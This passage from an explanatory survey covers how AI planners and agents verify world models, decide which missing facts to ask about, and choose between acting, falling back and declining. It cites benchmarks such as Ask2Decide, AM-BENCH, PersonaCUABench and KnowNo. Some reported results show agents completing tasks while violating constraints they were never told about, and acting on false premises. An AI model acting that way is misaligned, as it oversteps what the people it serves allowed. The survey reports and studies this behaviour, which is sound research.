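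CURE also helps to decide what to do when a choice fails. Kim and colleagues varied how many of the training clips departed from a default action. When 5 percent departed from it, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5 percent did, the larger search raised regret slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Recording 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips from the original source reduced it only to 0.38.

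An ensemble of ten world models that scored each action pessimistically performed fairly close to CURE. Averaged over four domains, its regret was 0.43 with the least data and 0.13 with the most, compared with 0.39 and 0.11 for CURE. Ensemble disagreement can therefore be useful for comparing actions even if it poorly predicts how error grows within a rollout.

These experiments don't test long sequences of separate choices, because the planner chose one action for the whole video. Like a conformal margin, CURE's margin assumes that the world still works as it did in the recordings, so it can't reveal later changes, such as the city closing the bridge last night.

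### Bringing in rules and separate verifiers

A check can catch more if it uses information that the rollout did not, such as physical constraints. The system in *From Passive Video to Editable Experience* (2026) tests each generated robot movement for joint-limit violations, collisions, unstable grasps and jerky motion. If a movement fails, the planner gets a description of the error and tries again until every test is passed. These tests can show that the arm can make the movement, but not that the object will respond as the model predicts.

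Other systems train a second model as the verifier. *HaWMPO* (2026) generates video from recorded actions, compares it with the real camera footage, and trains a network to predict the mismatch. The network takes as input eight imagined frames at a time, along with the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. The first image serves as a fixed reference, which could help expose slow drift. For language agents, Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, use a small learned transition model to keep the agent's imagined states consistent, and report higher success on four sets of graph-based planning tasks.

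A verifier that judges an imagined outcome depends on the world model that produced that outcome. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a critic checks whether the imagined final scene meets the goal, such as a red block ending up to the left of a blue one. With a world model called RLA-WM, the critic approved no plan within the allowed number of attempts in 38 percent of cases, and the robot carried out an unapproved plan. Those plans succeeded 67 percent of the time, while approved plans succeeded 59 percent of the time, so the critic's approval was of very little use in predicting success with that world model.

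### Planning with a model written as code

If people can state the rules of a task, a program can calculate each next state exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs from plain-English rules. They accepted a program if it had the right form, ran without errors and preserved certain *invariants*, which are conditions that must hold in every state, such as a stock level never falling below zero. In some runs, a second language model also reviewed the code.

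The accepted programs for three small worlds matched hand-written reference versions throughout all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps each. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, it made at least one error in every rollout. A program can still contain a mistake, but it doesn't add a new random error at each step.

The team then compared planners in one of these worlds, a simulated software project. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the technical debt (shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later).

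| How the planner chose actions | Steps ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead through the true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Look-ahead through the verified program | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple fixed rule, no model | 0 | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 0 | 3.8 |
| Look-ahead through a language model | 2 | 0.0 |

Planning with the language model's predictions did worse than acting at random, but the comparison has a serious flaw. When the software couldn't read the language model's reply as a state, it treated the action as having no effect. The score of 0.0 therefore reflects both false predictions and badly formatted replies, and the team didn't record how many of each. The language model also looked only two steps ahead, because each 12-step episode already took 86 seconds to plan, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program. It was a small model with 7 billion parameters, far behind the best of late 2026.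 The result shows how badly planning can go with a faulty model, but not how well current language models would do.

The same small model wrote less accurate programs as the number of interacting rules grew. Its programs answered all test cases correctly for worlds with 4 rules, 53 percent for worlds with 8, and 15 percent for worlds with 16. The acceptance checks passed every program written by an even smaller language model, though each of those programs got at least one case wrong.

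### What a replay test leaves unproved

When nobody can supply the rules, a developer can test a program against recorded experience. A *replay test* runs the program on each recorded state and action, then compares its output with the recorded next state. A mismatch means there is an error in the program or the record. Even a program that matches every record may be wrong about situations that were not recorded.

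Schwoebel and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that looks up the most similar case among 10,000 stored transitions. It reproduced all eight test rollouts exactly, because the rollouts followed the same kind of behaviour as the stored data. It was right on only 30 percent of test cases chosen to cover every branch of the rules.

Programs can have the same problem. When a language model had to infer the software project's rules from recorded transitions alone, its programs were right on 43 percent of the test cases, compared with 100 percent when it was given the rules. A larger coding model reproduced about 90 percent of the recorded transitions but got only 33 percent of the test cases right. In this world, bugs increase by a quarter of the technical debt, rounded down, and random play rarely builds up enough debt to reveal that rule.

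The van's journey log has the same gap if it contains no heavy vans, so programs with weight limits of 3.5 and 7.5 tonnes would both pass the replay test.

A program can also predict the world correctly without representing the planner's goal. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested agents on 25 games whose rules and goals they had to work out by playing. Agents scored higher if they needed fewer actions compared with people. With Claude Opus 4.8, one version of the system repaired its program automatically whenever a replay test failed, while another let the agent request a model when it wanted one. The version with automatic repair produced programs that matched the recorded transitions much more accurately, but it scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 for the other version. Each version was run only once, so the gap may be partly due to chance. In a later comparison with four models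 from late 2026, every version averaged at least 98.68, and automatic repair reduced the number of actions that the Claude models needed.

Carefully chosen transitions can distinguish between programs that fit earlier transitions equally well. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible versions of the software project's rules and eliminated each version that made a wrong prediction. With random actions, two of the five hidden rules they tried were still unresolved when the test ended. A planner identified all five, after an average of 11.2 transitions, by choosing actions on which the remaining versions disagreed and deliberately building up debt when they agreed.

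## Finding missing facts and deciding what to ask

A planner that might be missing a fact has to decide whether finding out is worth the time. A dispatcher who checked nothing would send some vans to closed bridges, and checking everything would leave no time to send any. Decision theory gives an exact rule for this choice, but only for facts the planner already treats as uncertain.

### What a fact is worth

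The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. Suppose the bridge has a 0.10 probability of being closed. If the van takes the bridge without checking, the trip averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 minutes, which is still faster than the 35-minute ring road. If the dispatcher knew the bridge's status first, the van would take the ring road only when the bridge was closed, and the average would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 35 = 21.5 minutes. The value of information is therefore 4.5 minutes, so a 2-minute call to check saves 2.5 minutes on average.

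| Probability of closure | Best average without knowing | Average if known first | Value of knowing | Does the call pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | no |
| 0.01 | 20.6 | 20.15 | 0.45 | no |
| 0.05 | 23 | 20.75 | 2.25 | yes, barely |
| 0.10 | 26 | 21.5 | 4.5 | yes |
| 0.25 | 35 | 23.75 | 11.25 | yes |
| 0.90 | 35 | 33.5 | 1.5 | no |

The information is most valuable when the probability is 0.25, where the two routes are equally good. The call is worth making when the probability is between about 0.04 and 0.87. Outside that range, the planner is already so likely to pick the right route that an answer would rarely change its choice.

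A planner that assumes the records are correct is in the first row. It gives closure a probability of zero, so it never calls, however wrong the records are. If the bridge is actually closed one day in ten, the planner loses an average of 2.5 minutes per trip compared with calling, but its own calculation shows no loss.

The call saves time only because the planner can switch to the ring road. After the call, the predicted time by bridge will be 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1, which still averages 26. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, crediting the principle to work by Howard in 1966. If a planner scores each check by how much it lowers the expected loss of one fixed action, every check scores zero minus the penalty for making it, so the planner never checks anything.

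A fact can also greatly affect the outcome but be of no use to the planner. Roadworks outside the depot might add 10 minutes to both routes. The customer would like to know about the delay, but it doesn't affect which route the van should take.

### Questions as part of the plan

A planner can treat the phone call as one more action to choose from. The standard framework for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), for which Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, cite a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. It adds observations to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. The planner doesn't know which state it is in, so it keeps a *belief* b, which gives each possible state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief to

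b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action may have led, and the first factor favors states in which the observation was likely. The planner then looks for the action with the best expected total, counting what it may learn along the way:

V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and each observation o leads to its own updated belief b′. With a 0.10 probability of closure, taking the bridge scores −26, taking the ring road scores −35, and calling first scores −2 − 21.5 = −23.5. The best plan is therefore to call, then take the bridge if it is open and the ring road if it is closed. This plan follows from comparing the scores, so the planner needs no separate rule for when to call.

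The same calculation works when answers are unreliable. If the bridge office is wrong one time in ten, the chance that the bridge is closed is 1.2 percent after an answer of "open" and 50 percent after an answer of "closed." The call then saves 2.7 minutes on average instead of 4.5, which is still just enough to make up for the time it takes.

Exact solutions are often infeasible to compute for larger problems, and even an exact solution can assign value only to learning about unknowns that the model represents. None of the model's states include the ship from the earlier example, so the planner computes the value of asking about ships as zero.

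Someone or something therefore has to supply the list of possible unknowns. A language model can do this from memory, but it also has to pick out the few that could change the plan.

### Facts that matter and facts that only sound important

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find missing facts and decide what to ask, using a benchmark called Ask2Decide. Its 43 tasks include vehicle routing, nurse rosters and crew scheduling. The agent gets a short request and a set of records that lack several facts about the day. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, has those facts. For example, a truck may have broken down this morning, or a nurse's certificate may have lapsed although the records still list it. The agent can question the operator, run an optimisation solver and submit a plan.

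Because each task is an optimisation problem, the solver can also compute how much each hidden fact matters. Tang and colleagues give a plan x a loss ℓ of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best, up to 1. The *regret* of a hidden fact h is then

Δ = minₓ max {ℓ(x if h is false), ℓ(x if h is true)}

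The regret of h is the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the agent doesn't know whether h holds. For the van, taking the ring road on an open day takes 75 percent longer than necessary, a loss of 0.75. Taking the bridge on a closed day takes more than twice as long as necessary, which counts as a loss of 1. The ring road is the safer choice, so the bridge's status has a regret of 0.75.

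Regret identifies the facts that could change the plan but, unlike the value of information, doesn't account for how likely they are to do so. The bridge's status has a regret of 0.75 whether the bridge is closed one day in ten or one in a thousand, although at one in a thousand a 2-minute call would be a waste of time.

A candy-blending task shows why the solver has to check whether a correction changes the plan, not just the profit. The best blend today earns $2,800. If the records' outdated price for glucose syrup were right, the best profit would be $3,250, and if their price for maltose were right, it would be $5,110. Correcting either price lowers the best profit, but only the maltose correction changes the best blend, so the regret is 0 for the glucose price and 0.093 for the maltose price.

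Many relevant facts have a *twin*, a fact of the same form about another object that makes no difference to the best plan. In a task with two minibuses, one hidden fact is that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Its twin is that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which the best plan already allows for. An agent that asks about everything will find both facts, but one that works out where its plan has little slack should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

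How much a fact matters can depend on which other facts the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows every other hidden fact. For a 25-minute limit on ride times, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. So an agent can't always rank its questions once and ask them in that order.

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator that answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" gives the agent no information. They also gave each model a version of every task that included all the facts. The models' initial plans were infeasible 5 to 28 percent of the time with all the facts and 58 to 98 percent of the time without them.

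| Model | Questions per task | Initial plan infeasible | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Infeasible after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. This is a weak preference for relevant facts, and some of it could be chance because each task was run only once. The preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks with many named flights, vessels or clients, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

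The benchmark bans general questions, which makes it harder than many real conversations. A dispatcher who asks a colleague "anything unusual today?" may well hear about the ship, and open questions are one of the few ways to learn about something the asker has no concept of. The results measure how well agents choose specific questions, and they probably understate what agents could learn from a colleague who volunteers information.

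When the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. This helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost no questions, because a rejection shows that something is wrong and often which part of the plan to fix. But the benchmark doesn't penalize rejections, whereas in practice discovering an error late can waste time, as when a van driver loses the hour by learning about the closure only at the barrier.

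Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of replies from a language model given simple instructions to play the operator. The agent's initial plans were infeasible in 33 percent of sessions with people and 48 percent with this simulated operator. After revisions, the rates were 8 and 6 percent. Judging by these sessions, an ordinary simulated user makes asking look harder than it is with people, and recovering from a mistake slightly easier.

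For the main results, Tang and colleagues therefore built a second simulated operator that imitates the human replies, including how often people leave out the correcting fact. But the participants weren't experts in routing or rostering, worked from written notes, and saw an automatic check of each plan, so real dispatchers might answer differently.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

Some gaps stop an agent from working, while others let it finish the wrong job. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these gaps on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six in which either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four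 *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

The table gives the share of runs that finished the task, obeyed its constraints, or did both. The last column is an estimate of how many would have done both if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Both | Both, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
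| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents finished as often with the constraints missing as with the complete task, but every run that finished broke at least one of those constraints, so the score was zero. That score is harsh, because nobody had told the agents about the constraints. They could have complied only through luck, caution or asking, and their questions got no reply. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent can finish a task without knowing its constraints. A dispatcher has to ask for a missing delivery address, for example, but can send a van without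 knowing about a bridge's weight limit.

To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. This generously assumes that one question would reveal everything the agent lacked, yet success with missing constraints rose by only 3.2 points. Since about three quarters of runs succeed on complete tasks, that gain implies that agents asked a question in roughly 4 percent of the runs with missing constraints. A vague mention of a rule helped far more than the chance to ask about it, since compliance was 46.6 percent when constraints were ambiguous and 4.7 percent when they were missing.

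How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. A low rate of asking may therefore be partly due to the harness.

### How often the newest models ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks for simulated users. Each user put the task in their own words, often left out requirements, and could answer up to five questions. In the information tasks, the agent looked things up and reported back. In the action tasks, it did something for the user, such as sending an email or booking a stay.

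| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The remaining three models asked questions in 3 to 5 percent of information tasks and 17 to 27 percent of action tasks. Many of the questions on action tasks were requests for confirmation from users who had asked to review the work first.

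Only 24 percent of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and 23 percent had nothing to do with any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only 15 percent of them were about an omitted requirement, compared with 42 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The average share of requirements it met fell from 0.434 to 0.421, which could be due to chance. On action tasks whose original instruction was already complete, forcing a question lowered the share from 0.583 to 0.472. In the tasks that went from pass to fail, the simulated user had added a constraint, such as a year that didn't match the website's data, and the agent followed it.

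This is weak evidence against asking, because 78 percent of the simulated users' answers contained details that weren't in the task. But it does show that an answer can introduce a false premise, just as a wrong entry in the records can. Missing information also wasn't the main problem in these tasks. Among the runs that scored below the original request, 17 percent lost points only on things the user had never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent acted on a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong.

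### When an answer comes too late

A call to the bridge office is worth 4.5 minutes if it's made before the van leaves, and nothing once the van has reached the barrier. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value in computer tasks. They took 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information and supplied it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves, so the experiment measures the effect of an answer's timing separately from an agent's skill at noticing the gap.

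The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how well they repair real code. An *input* is a detail such as which data source the agent should use.

| Missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
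| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped far more at the 10 percent mark than at the 30 percent mark, presumably because almost every later step depends on it. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal even at the 90 percent mark raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. A programmer can often rewrite code after learning what it was for, so how quickly an answer becomes less useful depends on how much of the work the agent can undo. Each row for MCP-Atlas covers fewer than 30 combinations of task and model,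 so small differences there mean little.

In a separate test of 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, the agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and there is no comparable measurement for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

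### Looking instead of asking

An agent can often check a fact itself, for example by opening a cupboard or testing whether a tool still works. Song and Cai's method, EnvProbe, lets an agent use a step to look up the true value of one of its beliefs instead of acting. It gives each belief a score from 0 to 1 on four counts and adds them up:

- how important the belief is to the task
- how closely it bears on the next action
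- how long ago the agent last checked it
- how unsure the agent reports being

If the highest total passes a threshold, the agent checks that belief and then plans again.

For example, the bridge's status might score 1 for importance, 1 for its link to the next action, 0.8 for age and 0 for doubt, because the planner treats the bridge as certainly open. The total is 2.8. The van's fuel level might score 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The planner would check the bridge first, even though its doubt score is 0.

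A planner that checks only its low-confidence beliefs can't catch an error it is confident about. If a planner has ten false beliefs and is confident in six of them, checking the others will find four errors at most. The van's planner can't discover the bridge's closure this way, because it gives the closure a probability of zero.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1 percent of the agent's beliefs were right at the end, compared with 31.3 percent when it checked on a fixed schedule. When EnvProbe ignored the agent's reports of its own doubt and chose what to check only by importance and relevance to the next action, accuracy rose to 49.1 percent, but task success fell from 20.5 to 8.2 percent. Each check uses up a step, so an agent can end with accurate beliefs and no steps left to act on them.

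The advantage was smaller in worlds where objects and routes changed on their own, at 34.1 percent compared with 30.3 percent on the fixed schedule. In another comparison in the paper, an agent that made no checks in these worlds scored 38.7 percent. The 34.1 and 38.7 percent figures may come from different runs, but it is unclear whether checking helped in these worlds.

### Keeping guesses apart from facts

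Checking every precondition of every candidate plan would take too long, so a planner may guess whether some of them hold. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner that keeps the facts it has observed separate from a world model's predictions. If a prediction is close to 50–50 or the model is too uncertain, the planner checks the fact in the environment. Otherwise it uses the prediction, but only to discard plans that probably won't work. Before the planner acts, a verifier confirms that every precondition of the chosen plan has been observed or follows from observed facts.

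Suppose a world model predicts that the bridge is probably open. The van's planner could use this to drop the ring road from its shortlist, but the bridge route would fail the final check until someone confirmed the bridge was open. A wrong prediction can therefore waste time or eliminate a good plan, but it can't send the van to a closed bridge.

Qu proves that the chosen plan is feasible with probability at least

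1 − Σ ε(p)

where ε(p) is the chance that the check of fact p gave a wrong answer. With three checks that are each wrong 1 percent of the time, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 97 percent, however bad the world model is. This assumes that the starting observations are correct and that the verifier never passes an infeasible plan. A verifier with an incomplete list of preconditions breaks the second assumption. If crossing the bridge has no precondition about ships, the plan can pass with every listed fact confirmed.

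On 134 simulated household tasks, the method succeeded 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the best earlier agent, a difference of about half a task. Before the system had learned from several rounds of its own failures, it succeeded 88 percent of the time. When Qu removed the final check, the failure rate rose from 2 to 9 percent, which is better evidence that the check matters than these success rates.

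### When a remembered fact needs checking

Whether to check a fact also depends on how the agent will use it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

Suppose the address has a 10 percent chance of being out of date, a check costs $1 and is right 90 percent of the time, and holding the parcel back costs $10. The table compares the average cost of three choices for parcels that would be lost if sent to the wrong address.

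| Parcel | Send unchecked | Check, send if confirmed | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 of documents | $0.50 | at least $1 | $10 |
| $200 phone | $20 | $4.80 | $10 |
| $2,000 watch | $200 | $22.80 | $10 |

The agent should send the documents, check the address for the phone, and hold back the watch without checking. Even a confirmed address would have a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of about $24 for the watch. Sending the watch would not be worthwhile whatever the check found, so there is no reason to check. Wang and colleagues prove that with an imperfect check, as the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting to checking (unless the check costs too much) and then to declining. The memory stays the same as the stakes change, so a score based on the memory alone cannot always identify the right choice.

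The AMV-Guard system applies this to language-model agents. Before an action with lasting effects, it lists the remembered facts the action relies on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and picks the check with the highest value of information. It recalculates after each answer. It also looks two checks ahead, because two answers together can change a decision that neither would change alone.

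In a simulated environment, AMV-Guard used 34 percent fewer resources on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs. By the paper's measure, both approved every safe action and no harmful ones. A policy that always ran every check used more resources and still had a harmful-approval rate of 24 percent, because some checks were noisy and some facts had no check available. AMV-Guard had learned its error estimates from training cases in the same environment. In a second environment, a simpler version of the system reduced resource use by 21 percent, with slightly lower task success.

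### Trying to break an action's assumptions

To evaluate AMV-Guard, Wang and colleagues tested which facts each action depended on. They ran the action in a simulated state where all of its listed premises held, then made one premise false and ran it again. If the outcome changed, the action depended on that premise. If making either of two premises false had no effect, they made both false together. For example, if a driver can deliver a parcel using either a key or a door code, the delivery fails only when both are removed.

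A planner with a reasonable simulator could use the same procedure to choose its questions. The van's planner can't learn from simulation whether the bridge is open, but it can simulate the trip with the bridge closed, find that it takes 80 minutes, and conclude that the question is worth asking. If it changes the color of the customer's door in the simulation, the trip still takes 20 minutes, so it doesn't need to ask about the color. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that the solver that scores plans in their benchmark could also rank the agent's possible questions by how much the answers might matter.

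This test doesn't require an estimate of how likely a premise is to be false, so it works even if the planner assigns zero probability to the bridge being closed. To decide whether the answer is worth a 2-minute call, the planner still needs a nonzero probability of closure, which could come from records of past closures. The test also covers only listed premises and relies on the simulator's rules. If those rules let a 5-tonne van cross regardless of the posted weight limit, changing the limit in the simulation will have no effect, and the planner will wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

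## Deciding whether to act, fall back or decline

If the dispatcher phones the bridge office and nobody answers, the planner has to decide with the information it has. It can send the van over the bridge, send it by the slower ring road, or keep the parcel at the depot. Every planner reaches this point once no remaining check is worth making.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose success gains 10 points, failure loses 90, and declining scores 0. If the plan succeeds with probability p, acting is worth on average

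10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

The planner gains points on average by acting only when p is above 0.9. At 0.95 it gains an average of 5 points, and at 0.85 it loses an average of 5.

Declining usually has a cost of its own, because the customer still has no parcel. If success gains G, failure loses L and declining costs c, acting is better when

p > (L − c) / (G + L)

With the same gain and loss, a penalty of 5 points for declining lowers the threshold to 0.85, and a penalty of 50 lowers it to 0.4. At a penalty of 90, declining is as bad as failing, so the planner should act on any chance of success. A good fallback raises the threshold. If a safer plan reliably gains 5 points, the planner should choose the risky one only when its probability of success is above 0.95.

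The van's fallback is the ring road. The bridge is 15 minutes faster than the ring road when open and 45 minutes slower when closed, so the van should take the bridge only if the chance that it is open exceeds 45/60, or 0.75.

These decisions depend on the accuracy of p, the planner's estimate of the probability that a plan will succeed. If the planner reports 0.95 for plans that succeed 85 percent of the time, it predicts an average gain of 5 points per plan but loses an average of 5. The optimizer's curse makes such overestimates likely. If the planner treats a false record as certain, p is 1 and the plan passes any threshold.

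### Three rules and what they cost

A planner that maximises expected value weights every outcome by its probability. One that guards against the worst case compares only the worst outcome of each option. A third kind rejects any plan whose chance of success falls below a fixed level, whatever is at stake. The table shows the van's route under each rule, with the fixed level set at 95 percent.

| Chance the bridge is closed | Average trip by bridge | Expected value | Worst case | Fixed level |
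|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20.06 minutes | bridge | ring road | bridge |
| 0.10 | 26 minutes | bridge | ring road | ring road |
| 0.30 | 38 minutes | ring road | ring road | ring road |

Maximising expected value saves the most time over many trips if the estimated probabilities and losses are accurate. They are hardest to estimate for rare disasters. Suppose success gains 10 points and failure loses a million. Acting then loses about 90 points on average if the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, but gains 9.9 if it is 1 in 10 million. Ten thousand trials without a failure wouldn't settle which probability is right, because a 1 in 10,000 failure has a 37 percent chance of not occurring in that many trials.

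The main advantage of guarding against the worst case is that it needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them. But it adds 15 minutes to the van's trip every day the bridge is open, even if the bridge closes only one day in a thousand. The choice also depends on which disasters someone has thought to list. If the list includes a fallen tree that could delay traffic on the ring road for two hours, the same rule sends the van over the bridge. A milder version assumes the least favourable probability in a range. If the chance of closure is between 5 and 30 percent, the planner assumes 30 and takes the ring road. If it is between 5 and 20 percent, the planner assumes 20, which gives an average of 32 minutes by the bridge, and takes the bridge.

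A fixed confidence threshold for acting is easy to state and test, and nobody has to estimate the loss from failure. If the stakes never change, it can match the expected-value rule. For example, when success gains 10 and failure loses 90, acting has a positive expected value only if the chance of success is above 0.9. When the stakes vary, a fixed threshold allows some actions that risk too much and blocks others that risk little. A 95 percent threshold lets an agent ship a $2,000 watch to an address that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $100, but stops it from posting $5 of documents to an address that is 90 percent certain.

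### A robot that asks when two actions remain

A robot given orders in ordinary language often can't tell which of several actions the user wants. SayCan, an early planner for such robots, prioritized skills relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the robot's current situation, but it didn't ask for clarification. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that added a rule for asking.

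Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks the right option from the five, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

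These scores are often too high or too low, so the method sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, using past cases with known answers. Suppose the model's scores for the right action in nine past cases were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a target of 80 percent, the cut-off is the eighth score from the top, 0.30, and the robot keeps every option scoring at least that much. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead. If they score 0.50 and 0.35, both remain, and the robot asks which one the user means. A target of 90 percent would lower the cut-off to 0.10, and the robot would ask in both examples.

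If the user always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong action only when the right one is missing from the set it kept. The cut-off controls how often this happens. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past run by the lowest confidence among its correct steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole run. They calibrated on 400 past cases and made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee has a 99 percent chance of holding for the particular cases they collected.

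KnowNo was tested on two real robots, with a 2023 language model from Google. One was a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the model's instructions. The other handled objects in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler rule that adds up the highest scores until they reach a chosen total.

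| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Adding up scores | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Adding up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met their targets of 75 percent for sorting and 85 percent for the kitchen, but the kitchen robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover failures in execution, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The robots also asked for help in most runs, but Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so this is weak evidence of how often a robot would ask in an ordinary kitchen.

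The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the system asks more questions. On the kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. In a test without the robot, its plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but it asked questions in 86 percent of cases.

Option E is useful because it lets the model express doubt when none of the listed actions seems right. It accounts for missing actions but not false premises. If the robot's camera labels the metal bowl as plastic, the model may be confident in an action that ruins the microwave. The method also uses one fixed error level for all failures, so a fire in the microwave counts the same as a doughnut in the wrong place.

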